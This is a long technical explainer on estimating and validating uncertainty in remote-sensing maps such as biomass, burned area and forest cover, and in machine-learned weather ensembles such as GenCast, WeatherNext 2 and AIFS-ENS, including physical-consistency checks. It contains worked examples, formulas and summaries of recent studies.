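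*From pixels to parcels* (2024) estimated standard errors for the average forest biomass on land parcels in New York State. It included errors from the reference data, the choice of sample, the input data and the scatter of observations around the model. That scatter was the dominant source of error for most parcels, up to 2,500 acres (about 1,000 hectares), largely because it was spatially correlated.

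A bias that affects the whole region does not shrink with averaging. Hudak, Bakken and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative evaluation of forest aboveground biomass density map products in Oregon*, compared ten maps with field measurements and noted that many biomass maps may report only modelling error. They explain that position errors average out over a region, but a fault in the equation that converts tree size into biomass may not. Saturation can also persist after averaging. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026), two biomass maps still underestimated the densest forests after being averaged over 10 km cells.

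The best map for single pixels may therefore be the wrong choice for a regional total. In Oregon, maps based on airborne laser data agreed best with field data for single plots and for stands averaging 18 hectares, while maps based on Landsat satellite images agreed best for counties and for 64,000-hectare hexagons.

The uncertainty of a change estimate also depends on the correlation between the errors in the two years. If each map has a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a correlation of r, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). With a σ of 60 tonnes per hectare, the difference has a standard deviation of 38 tonnes per hectare when r is 0.8 and 85 when the errors are independent. Using the same model and sensor in both years tends to keep r high, so part of the error cancels, but a new sensor or model version can remove this advantage. Global maps of biomass change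 have so far agreed poorly. *Past decade above-ground biomass change comparisons from four multi-temporal global maps* reports correlations between maps of only 0.11 to 0.29, and the mapped gains and losses were smaller than those in the reference data.

### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

A user might estimate a burned area by counting the pixels labelled as burned and multiplying by the area of a pixel. The estimate is right only if the number of burned pixels the map misses happens to equal the number of unburned pixels it labels as burned.

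In the invented example below, a map covers a million hectares and labels 10% of them as burned. Analysts choose 200 random points in the part mapped as burned and 800 in the rest, then check whether each point actually burned.

| Map label | Share of region | Sample points | Actually burned | Actually unburned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned | 10% | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Unburned | 90% | 800 | 40 | 760 |

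The estimated burned share is 0.10 × 170/200 + 0.90 × 40/800 = 0.13, or 130,000 hectares. Counting pixels gives 100,000. The map is 94% accurate, but it misses about 45,000 burned hectares and wrongly labels only 15,000 unburned hectares as burned. The missed area is large because the 5% error rate in the unburned class applies to nine times as much land as the burned class covers.

The sample also gives a standard error, without any assumption about how the map's errors are distributed. For each map class i with area share Aᵢ, let pᵢ be the fraction of its nᵢ points that burned. Then

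SE = √(Σ Aᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ)

which here is 0.0074, or about 7,400 hectares. The 95% range runs from roughly 115,500 to 144,500 hectares and excludes the pixel count. A simple random sample of 1,000 points without the map would have a standard error of about 10,600 hectares, so the map roughly doubles the value of each point.

In *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem with crop data from Iowa, where maize covered 35% of the sampled locations. One deliberately degraded version of the map was still 86% accurate but put maize at only 21%. They also tested the methods on real data on deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,386 reference points. Every method, including pixel counting, gave a figure between 5% and 6%. The map evidently had little bias here, but the reference points were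 needed to show that.

The correction requires a probability sample, in which every location has a known chance of selection above zero. Plots that crews chose because they were near a road do not qualify. For rare events such as deforestation, the guide suggests putting extra sample points around mapped clearings, where maps are most likely to miss part of the change.

Not every quantity can be checked in this way. The team behind WorldCereal, a global cropland map, drew 50,000 random sites before producing the map, and several experts judged each site from satellite images. Individual crops could not be identified from these images, so the team compared its crop-type maps with street-level photographs where these existed, and reported the result as agreement instead of accuracy. The guide's other main example, a canopy-height map called ECHOSAT, is checked mostly against held-out GEDI readings.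 GEDI does not sample north of 51.6°N, so the map's heights in the northern forests of Canada and Siberia are untested. Expert labels can also be wrong, and the guide cites disagreement rates of 30% or more between image interpreters.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to averages and to statistical relationships. To estimate an average, the analyst takes the mean of the whole map and subtracts the map's mean error at randomly sampled sites:

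estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷⱼ − (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

Here ŷ is the mapped value and y is the true one. The first sum runs over all N pixels and the second over the n sampled sites, which must be separate from the training data. For a large map, the standard error is close to the standard deviation of the map's errors divided by √n.

Suppose a biomass map of a province has a mean of 150 tonnes per hectare, and at 400 random plots it is 12 tonnes too low on average. The corrected mean is 162 tonnes per hectare. If the errors have a standard deviation of 60 tonnes, the standard error is 3 tonnes. If biomass itself varies with a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, crews without a map would need about 1,100 plots for the same precision. The result is valid even if neighbouring errors are strongly correlated, because it relies on the random choice of plots. Clustered plots give less information than scattered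 ones, though.

Economists and ecologists often need a slope, such as the change in forest cover with elevation. Models that pull predictions towards the middle tend to flatten these slopes. Lu and colleagues estimated the elevation slope for the United States from 67,968 mapped locations, and the 95% confidence interval was narrow but missed the true value. When they corrected the estimate with 500 ground-truth points, the interval contained the true value and was much narrower than the interval from those points alone. Across their tests, adding the map to the ground-truth points gave the same precision as having up to 17 times as many points without it.

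This guarantee is weaker when sites were sampled unevenly and nobody recorded each site's chance of selection. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) shows that a statistical adjustment can then leave a systematic error that the reported standard error does not include. An adjustment that corrects the average can also leave a slope wrong. If the selection probabilities are known, weighting each site by the inverse of its probability keeps the correction unbiased, however the errors are arranged in space. The 2026 guide therefore recommends that mapmakers publish their validation sample with those probabilities.

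### The dispute over cross-validation

Many projects have no probability sample and rely on cross-validation. The developer divides the labelled sites into groups, trains the model on all but one group and tests it on that one, repeating this until every group has been tested. Random cross-validation assigns each site to a group at random, while spatial cross-validation keeps sites in the same block of land together, sometimes with a buffer around the test block.

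Critics of random groups point out that field sites usually lie in clusters, so most test sites have a training site close by, while much of the map does not. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) collect the main results in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. Ploton and colleagues (2020) mapped forest biomass in central Africa, and the share of variance their model explained (R²) ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. Ludwig and colleagues (2023) re-examined global maps of nematodes (microscopic worms) and a leaf trait. Switching from random to spatial groups lowered R² from 0.46 to 0.19 for nematodes and from 0.62 to 0.30 for the leaf trait. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found in simulations that spatial methods generally estimated model performance better than random groups did, and that methods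 combining blocks with buffers did best.

Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They simulated biomass in the Amazon basin, so they knew the true value at every pixel. When the training sites were spread at random, spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the map's error, because it tested the model at points much farther from the training data than most of the map is. They recommend probability sampling, with random cross-validation as a possible fallback. But in the same simulation, random cross-validation considerably overstated accuracy when the sites were clustered.

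The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. A test is too easy if its sites are closer to the training data than the map's pixels are, and too hard if they are farther away. Linnenbrink and colleagues favour dividing the sites into groups so that these distances match. If most of the map lies about 30 km from the nearest training site, test sites should also be about 30 km from the nearest site outside their group. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that does this by clustering nearby sites and merging the clusters into groups until the distances match.

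Linnenbrink and colleagues extended the Amazon simulation to four arrangements of training sites, with 100 repeats of each. Distance matching gave reliable error estimates for random, uneven and clustered sites. When the whole mapped area lay outside the training region, both distance matching and spatial cross-validation underestimated the error. However the existing sites are divided, they cannot be used to measure how the model performs in conditions that none of them represents. A random sample of new sites avoids the dispute over how to divide existing ones, but it requires funding for fieldwork.

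The choice of test can also affect which model looks best. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) mapped old forests in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. In spatial blocks without a buffer, the foundation model TESSERA scored 0.08 higher in AUPRC (maximum 1) than ordinary satellite features. With a 10 km buffer, its lead shrank to 0.04, with a 95% range of −0.01 to 0.11. Because that range includes zero, the stricter test could not confirm the advantage, though it may be real.

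### Area of applicability

A single accuracy figure, even a good one, need not hold in every part of a map. In 2021 Meyer and Pebesma proposed marking the area of applicability, the part where the inputs resemble those used in training. The method has four steps:

1. Put all inputs, such as elevation and satellite brightness, on a common scale, and give more weight to those that matter most to the model.
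2. For each new pixel, find the distance to the most similar training site in terms of these inputs, and divide it by the average distance between training sites. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for each training site, using only sites from other cross-validation groups, and take the highest value after removing outliers as the threshold.
4. Mark every pixel above the threshold as outside the area of applicability.

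If the average distance between training sites is 4 units, a pixel 1.2 units from its nearest match has an index of 0.3. A pixel 3.4 units away has an index of 0.85, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. The calculation needs no labels from the new region, so mapmakers can run it before they pay to process images of a whole continent.

The threshold depends on how the sites are split for cross-validation. Random splits leave similar sites in both the training and test data, which gives a low threshold, so the high accuracy estimate applies to only a small area. In the Amazon simulation, cross-validation estimates were closer to the truth when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only the pixels inside the area of applicability.

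The method can miss differences that the inputs do not record, such as wood density. It also gives little indication of how large the error is. In preliminary results on soil carbon in Estonia, OSGeo's *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* reports that a high index often coincided with wide or poorly calibrated ranges, but not for every soil type and land cover. The nearest match can also be a single unusual site. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) suggests also checking the local density of training points.

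### When published maps disagree

Comparing two maps can expose stated errors that are too small. Suppose two maps' estimates of average biomass differ by 20 tonnes per hectare, and each estimate has a stated standard error of 3 tonnes per hectare. If their errors are independent, the difference should have a standard error of about 4.2 tonnes per hectare, so a gap of 20 means that at least one map has a larger error than stated.

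Forest-area maps are harder to test in this way because they define forest differently. *Global forest dataset incongruence creates high uncertainties* (Castle, Newton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight widely used global maps. Together, the maps label 6.8 billion hectares as forest, but all eight agree on only 26% of that area. Converting them to the same 500 m resolution raised agreement to 27%. Agreement was 47% among six maps that include sparse forest, so differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

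The choice of map can change a policy figure by far more than a typical margin of error. Depending on the map, forests hold between 2% and 37% of Kenya's biomass carbon, and between 23 million and 252 million people in India live in poverty in or near a forest. In the Făgăraș Mountains, four earlier maps of old-growth or similar forest show areas from 20,865 to 64,146 hectares. The confidence values for each pixel in one map do not measure these differences between maps.

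Agreement between maps is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. The two biomass maps both underestimated biomass in dense forest, so they would partly agree there despite being wrong. Detecting that shared error would require reference data of higher quality than the maps.

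## Learned ensemble weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can test their stated uncertainty against a very large number of outcomes because they learn within days how each forecast turned out, whereas forest mapmakers may wait years for new reference data. Ensembles also make it easier to estimate the uncertainty of regional averages. Each member is a complete map of one possible future, so a forecaster can calculate a country's average temperature in each member and see how much the averages differ. The result is right only if the members' errors are correlated between locations as they are in reality.

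The 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. ECMWF makes such an estimate by combining observations with a short forecast. It repeats this process with small changes to both, then adds patterns of change that tend to grow quickly.

### Three ways to make a learned ensemble

The simplest method copies this approach by perturbing the starting state differently for each member and running an ordinary learned model from each one. One GraphCast step, for example, turns 50 starting states into 50 states six hours later. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, used perturbations based on the uncertainty of ERA5 and had to add further random ones to get enough spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, and it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for only 27% of the combinations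 of variable, height and lead time. According to *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the journal version of the paper, the members are also blurry because the underlying model learned to predict an average.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. One 12-hour step works as follows:

1. The model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state 12 hours earlier.
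2. The computer draws a field of pure random noise.
3. A network refines this field many times, guided by the two known states.
4. The model adds the refined field, which is now a predicted change in the weather, to the current state.

Another draw of noise gives another possible state. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, which took about eight minutes on one of Google's chips.

Developers train such a network by adding noise to real changes in the weather and having it recover the originals. In *PuYun-LDM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the noisy version as z′ = z + σε, where z is a compressed form of the change, ε is random noise and σ is the strength of the noise. The loss is a weighted squared error, which makes ordinary models produce blurry forecasts, but here the blur disappears as the noise is removed.

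For the storm of strength s that is equally likely to hit A or B, the noise might at first have a standard deviation of 5s, and the noisy field might be higher at A than at B by s. The chance that the storm is at A is then only 51%, so the network's best guess is two storms of about half strength. Later in the refinement, the noise might be down to s/2 and the difference between A and B might be s/2. The chance is then 88%, and the best guess is mostly a storm at A. By the last pass, the field contains one full storm, and the initial noise has determined where it is.

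Google's newer WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS use a third method, which trains the network directly on CRPS. The network takes the current weather and random numbers as input, and it runs only once per member for each step. During training, developers run it at least twice from the same start with different random numbers. The fair CRPS is lower when the members are close to the truth and when they differ from one another. The table gives the expected score for the same storm, summed over A and B.

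| Two-member forecast | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|
| Full storm at A in both members | s |
| Half-strength storm at both places in both members | s |
| Full storm in each member, at A or B at random | s/2 |
| Each member has full storms at both places or at neither, at random | s/2 |

The blurred forecast no longer has an advantage. But the last two rows have the same score, even though a member with two storms or none is impossible. CRPS is calculated separately for each place, so it does not penalize members that combine the weather at different places unrealistically. Developers can encourage realistic combinations by feeding the same few random numbers into the calculation for the whole map.

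### Scores against the physics-based ensemble

Learned ensembles are now in regular use. Google runs operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF runs AIFS-ENS alongside its physics-based ensemble. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental learned forecasts from ECMWF up to six weeks ahead. In November 2026, ECMWF reported that it was moving to real-time forecasts with its model that works directly from observations.

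In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its spread-to-error ratio was usually close to 1. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ERA5 and the physics-based ensemble with ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the centre's best estimate of the weather at a given time.

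*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested all the systems' forecasts of temperature 2 m above land throughout 2022 against the same operational analysis. Three days ahead, CRPS was 25% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 17% lower for the operational GenCast. WeatherNext 2 also did better on the energy score, which compares whole fields instead of single places, so its gains do not seem to come with unrealistic combinations of temperatures across places.

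The physics-based ensemble was clearly overconfident, with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.65 to 0.70 at short lead times and about 0.88 after five days. Both learned ensembles were well calibrated overall, although GenCast was slightly overconfident when its spread was large.

Weather services rarely issue raw output, so Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, adjusting its mean and variance at each grid cell based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction lowered CRPS by 14% and brought the spread-to-error ratio closer to 1 than either learned ensemble's. Much of the gap in calibration therefore reflects errors that a weather service can easily correct, but WeatherNext 2 still has a substantially lower CRPS.

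### Record-breaking weather

A learned model might do well on familiar weather and fail on weather more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with models that give a single forecast. They defined a heat record as a temperature above the highest in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

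The learned models GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, at most lead times when all weather is included. But HRES forecast record-breaking weather better than both models and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating, and expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because they train on the same data.

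Two replies in October 2026 challenged that reading. One was *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of the original study. They point out that an error measured only on observed records ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could reduce it by predicting records too often. They compared the models on 2022 weather, and the table shows their heat results converted to counts per 100 observed records.

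| Model | Records predicted | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised far more false alarms. It did best under a score that covered only observed records, and worst at longer lead times under a score that also counted false alarms. Neither score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and the second can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated information from calibration, all four models carried roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather carried somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after both models were statistically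 recalibrated, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, record type and lead time considered.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared the models when each caught the same share of records, and HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. This is the best evidence that the physics-based forecast has a real advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the results after recalibration.

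Wessel and colleagues make a different objection. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome, so the learned forecast will be less extreme even if both contain the same information. They illustrate this by comparing HRES with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, which uses the same physics. On record days, HRES was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, and had a much smaller error. A larger error on records therefore need not come from a failure to extrapolate.

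Comparing ensembles with each other avoids this problem. The table shows results for heat records in Wessel and colleagues' test. The middle column gives the improvement in the Brier score for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column gives the share of records hotter than every ensemble member, over lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records above every member |
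|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble predicted three days ahead. The ratio for WeatherNext 2 was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, but partly because it predicted too many, as its ratio of 0.72 shows.

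London broke its local temperature record on 19 July 2022. Twelve hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble still forecast temperatures that were too low, while GenCast assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The result depends partly on which dataset is used as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Both learned ensembles had been trained on the operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, though not at 84 hours. The learned ensembles again did better when compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. However, about half of the station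 records were still hotter than every member of each learned ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

For heat, the October results outweigh the earlier claim that physics-based forecasts are better on records. But they cover only one year and one variable, and a local record is not necessarily outside the training data, because the model may have trained on similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the advantage extends to tropical cyclones or extreme rain, which have far fewer test cases.

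### The butterfly-effect test

Calibration scores do not show why the members of an ensemble drift apart. Detailed simulations suggest that tiny differences grow fastest inside storms, where condensing water releases heat. Two almost identical simulations can have entirely different clouds after 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread through waves and through air flowing from the cloud tops. After about two weeks they reach even the largest weather patterns. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone could forecast, however precisely they measured the starting state.

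Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested whether learned models reproduce this growth. They took five members of ECMWF's set of starting states for 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, and shrank the perturbations to 0.1% of their usual size. They ran six models from these states for three days. Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast and FourCastNet are fully learned models that give a single forecast. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air flow from physical equations and uses a network for processes such as cloud formation. The sixth model, GenCast, used the same random noise for every member so that only the starting states differed.

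The reference was ICON, a physics-based model, run on a 2.5 km grid fine enough to simulate storms directly. Selz and Craig also ran ICON on 20, 40 and 80 km grids, because the learned models' output has less fine detail than their grids could represent. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the wind among the five members near the height of the jet stream and checked it against six criteria, and the learned runs fell into two groups.

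| Criterion | ICON | Runs without fast growth | Runs with numerical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast early growth | About 100,000-fold in 12 hours at 2.5 km | No; a slight fall in some runs | Some, but the amount varies widely |
| Growth concentrated where it rains | Yes | No | No, the noise is spread over the map |
| Pattern unlike that of an ordinary ensemble | Yes, correlation about 0.2 | No, correlation above 0.5 | Varies |
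| Growth starts at small scales | Yes | No, it moves straight to larger scales | Partly, because of the noise |
| Air flowing together or apart causes most early growth | Yes, more than half | No, 30–40% | No, under half |
| A limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach | About 12–13 days at 20 km | None | About 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM; unclear for FourCastNet and GenCast |

Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed it on a graphics processor (GPU), the hardware their developers intended, but not on an ordinary processor (CPU). GraphCast showed it on both, with about a fifth as much uncertainty on the CPU. GenCast showed weak early growth on a GPU, and Selz and Craig could not run it on a CPU. Real weather does not depend on the type of processor, so the differences between processors are strong evidence that the growth was not physical.

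The likely cause is rounding, because learned models use less precise arithmetic on GPUs and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny perturbations in the test. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different results from identical inputs. At small scales, the resulting differences stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level of real, fully developed uncertainty.

For the last criterion, Selz and Craig ran each model for 45 days with ten sizes of perturbation, from 100% to 0.1% of the usual initial error. They left out the 2.5 km version of ICON because it required too much computation. They recorded how long the uncertainty took to reach a fixed threshold. In ICON, reducing the initial error below about 10% added less and less time, because smaller errors grew faster. In the runs without fast growth, each reduction added as much time as the last, which would make the weather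 predictable indefinitely far ahead.

Neither a larger network nor the physical equations in NeuralGCM solved the problem. Selz and Craig think the training data are the reason. The analyses used for training contain errors about 1,000 times as large as the perturbations in the test, so they include no examples of almost identical, precisely known states growing apart. A model that learns the average outcome from such data should give almost the same forecast for two almost identical initial states.

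The test used one start date and five members, though its results are averages over the whole globe and many kinds of weather. It also compared the learned models with ICON, which is itself a model, rather than with the real atmosphere. Still, ICON's four versions agreed with one another on the main features, while no learned model matched all six.

### Why a calibrated ensemble can fail the test

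Operational forecasts start from larger errors than these. Selz and Craig point out that the butterfly effect would dominate only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. At today's size, errors grow directly at the scale of highs and lows, and most learned models appear to reproduce that growth. Even in the test, all the models had similar growth rates after about 48 hours. An ensemble can therefore have the right spread for today's forecasts and still fail all six criteria.

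This is a convincing defence of learned ensembles for ordinary forecasts several days ahead, where calibration can be checked directly. It is weaker for rare situations in which small-scale errors may matter more, such as large storm systems over North America or tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms. Failures in those cases would hardly show up in a yearly average.

The defence also doesn't apply to research on the limits of forecasting. A scientist who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, whereas ICON gives a limit of about two weeks. Selz and Craig suggest training a learned ensemble on physics-based simulations that start from tiny perturbations, but they expect it to work only for perturbations of that size and to be of little use for practical forecasting.

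### Noise in GenCast's ordinary forecasts

In *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (2026), Kim, Ryu and colleagues examined GenCast's ordinary ensembles, so the size of the perturbations cannot explain their results. They used forecasts from throughout 2021 to calculate energy spectra, which show how much of the wind's kinetic energy lies at each spatial scale. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study, reports that GenCast's ensemble spread grew realistically at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons. The spread grew too slowly at the largest and smallest scales, according to the summary in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026).

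At scales below about 400 km, GenCast's winds looked more like noise than weather. Energy at the smallest scales rose as the forecast went on, flattening the spectrum, whereas in the physics-based forecasts it fell, as friction and mixing would require. Kim and colleagues also split the wind into a rotating part and a converging or diverging part. These normally have different strengths at such scales, but in GenCast they were about equal, as in random noise. On maps, a grainy texture covered the sharp edges of the jet stream.

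These results complicate Price and colleagues' original claim that the spectra of GenCast's forecasts closely match ERA5's. A forecast can have a realistic amount of fine detail overall even if that detail doesn't resemble real weather. Kim's team suspected that noise left over from the diffusion process caused the flattening, but they found the same flattening in AIFS-ENS, which is trained on CRPS and doesn't use diffusion. The cause may therefore be the use of random inputs more generally.

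This noise may make little difference to a user who needs the temperature in a city, and GenCast's good CRPS is still valid. It is a more serious problem for anyone who feeds the winds into another model or studies how small weather systems develop.

### Rain ensembles that barely locate their errors

Nowcasts, which forecast rain over the next hour or two, give a more direct example of spread that is the right size but in the wrong places. Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (2026), tested a diffusion model called LDCast on 20 rain events in Belgium, half of them convective showers and half widespread, steadier rain. They compared it with STEPS, an older, non-neural method that moves the rain on the radar image along its current path and adds random variation. Each method produced 50 members on a 1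 km grid.

At most scales above 5 km, both methods had about the right spread for the size of their errors. To test whether the spread was also in the right places, Bonte and colleagues built an artificial copy of each ensemble. The copies kept the average forecast, each member's mix of light and heavy rain, and the typical size of the features that differed from the average, but the positions of those features were random.

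The artificial ensembles scored almost as well as the originals on how much of the actual error pattern could be built by combining the members' departures from the average, and on whether the members put rain in roughly the right area. The differences between members therefore gave forecasters almost no information about where the average forecast was likely to be wrong. A city planning for flash floods would get a fair idea of the overall uncertainty but little help in working out which districts had the least certain forecasts.

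STEPS did no better, so the weakness is not specific to learned models. Bonte and colleagues had not retrained LDCast on Belgian data, and a local version might locate its errors better. They do not necessarily expect a large improvement, since an earlier study found that LDCast's overall scores hardly fell outside its training region. They expect many weather services to use such models without retraining, because retraining takes time and requires a long archive of local radar data.

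## What it means for an output to be physically consistent

GenCast's ensembles scored well even though some of the fine detail in their winds looked more like noise than weather. Most accuracy and calibration scores compare one variable at a time with the truth, so they can miss faults in global totals or in the relations among variables. Physical consistency checks test for these faults. They cover six kinds of requirement, which do not all have the same ideal result.

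| Requirement | Example | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Humidity and rainfall are never negative | No violations |
| Exact conservation | The atmosphere neither gains nor loses dry air | No change |
| Open budgets | Water in the air changes only through evaporation and precipitation | Stored change equals inflow minus outflow |
| Approximate balances | Wind mostly follows from the pressure pattern | The same imbalance as in the real atmosphere |
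| Statistical structure | Winds have a typical amount of energy at each scale | The same statistics as in the real atmosphere |
| Response to a changed input | Two almost identical starting states grow apart | The same response as in the real atmosphere |

Bounds are the easiest constraints to check, because a tester only has to count the violations and add up their sizes. *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) mentions negative humidity as a known fault of learned weather models. Some bounds link two variables. For example, convective rain cannot exceed total rain, a rule that AIFS used to break.

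Staying within physical bounds is weak evidence that an output is physically consistent, since a developer can set every negative value to zero. Doing this to humidity also adds water. If two one-kilogram parcels of air have humidities of 0.5 and −0.1 grams per kilogram, the correction raises their total water from 0.4 to 0.5 grams.

### Dry air, water and energy

Over the length of a weather forecast, nothing adds dry air to the atmosphere or removes it. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre, so dividing it by gravity gives the mass of that air. The global mass of dry air is

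M = Σ Aᵢ (pᵢ/g − Wᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the area of grid cell i, pᵢ its surface pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and Wᵢ the mass of water vapour above each square metre. Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to M over the forecast and report its slope as a percentage of the starting mass per day. The slope should be zero. A total that fell for a few days and then recovered could also have a slope near zero, so it is worth plotting the curve as well.

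Some learned models do not output surface pressure, so testers have to estimate it from sea-level pressure. Kasteleyn and colleagues tested this estimate on a physics-based forecast that supplies both pressures. The estimate introduced a false daily cycle, which raised the measured drift over the first 12 hours from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day. Over ten days, the drift was 0.0003% a day with either the supplied or the estimated surface pressure, so the longer window is much more reliable when surface pressure has to be estimated.

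Sha and colleagues instead add up the dry air between two fixed pressure levels, 1000 and 1 hPa. The total mass of air between fixed pressures cannot change, so the calculated mass of dry air changes only when the water does. A model's surface pressure could fall by a tenth without affecting the result, so the version based on surface pressure is the better test.

Water is harder to check because the total is supposed to change. The full test compares the change in storage with the flows in and out:

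residual = evaporation − precipitation − change in stored water

The budget residual is inflow minus outflow minus the change in storage, with all three terms totaled over the globe for the same period. Suppose that in six hours of a forecast, evaporation adds an average of 0.70 mm of water to the air and precipitation removes 0.72 mm, yet the air holds 0.01 mm more than before. The residual is −0.03 mm, meaning that 0.03 mm of water has no source.

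Many archived forecasts don't include evaporation or precipitation. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore use a simpler measure, the percentage trend in the model's total water vapour minus the trend in ERA5 for the same days. This detects a model that steadily dries or moistens the air. It can't detect one that overestimates precipitation and evaporation by the same amount, and it penalizes a forecast whose weather differs from ERA5's even if the forecast's own water budget balances.

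The total energy of the atmosphere is

E = (1/g) Σ Aᵢ ∫ (c_p T + L q + Φ_s + ½(u² + v²)) dp

The integral runs from the top of the atmosphere to the surface. The four terms are the heat in the air (c_p is its heat capacity and T its temperature), the latent heat that its water vapour would release on condensing (L is the latent heat per kilogram and q the humidity), the potential energy due to the height of the ground, and the kinetic energy of the eastward and northward winds u and v. The stored energy should change only by the net radiation entering at the top minus the net energy passing into the surface:

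residual = net flux at the top − net flux into the surface − rate of change of E

Heat makes up most of this sum. An average kilogram of air holds about 250,000 J of heat, 6,000 J of latent heat, 2,000 J from the height of the ground and 100 J of kinetic energy. A blurred forecast that lost a tenth of its kinetic energy would lose only about 0.004% of its total energy, so a good energy budget is almost no evidence that the winds are realistic.

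All these sums are also global, so they miss local errors that cancel out. If a model removes air over Europe and creates the same amount over the Pacific, the total stays the same.

### Wind, pressure and temperature

Air tends to flow from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it. Away from the equator and the ground, the two effects nearly cancel, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure instead of across them. The wind that would balance them exactly is the geostrophic wind:

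u_g = −(1/(f R)) ∂Φ/∂φ, v_g = (1/(f R cos φ)) ∂Φ/∂λ

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude, R is the Earth's radius and f measures the local effect of rotation. Φ is the geopotential, which is the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity. A steeper pressure surface means a stronger wind. At 45° latitude, a drop of 100 m over 500 km gives a wind of about 19 m/s. Kasteleyn and colleagues leave out the band within 10° of the equator, where f is close to zero and the formula no longer holds.

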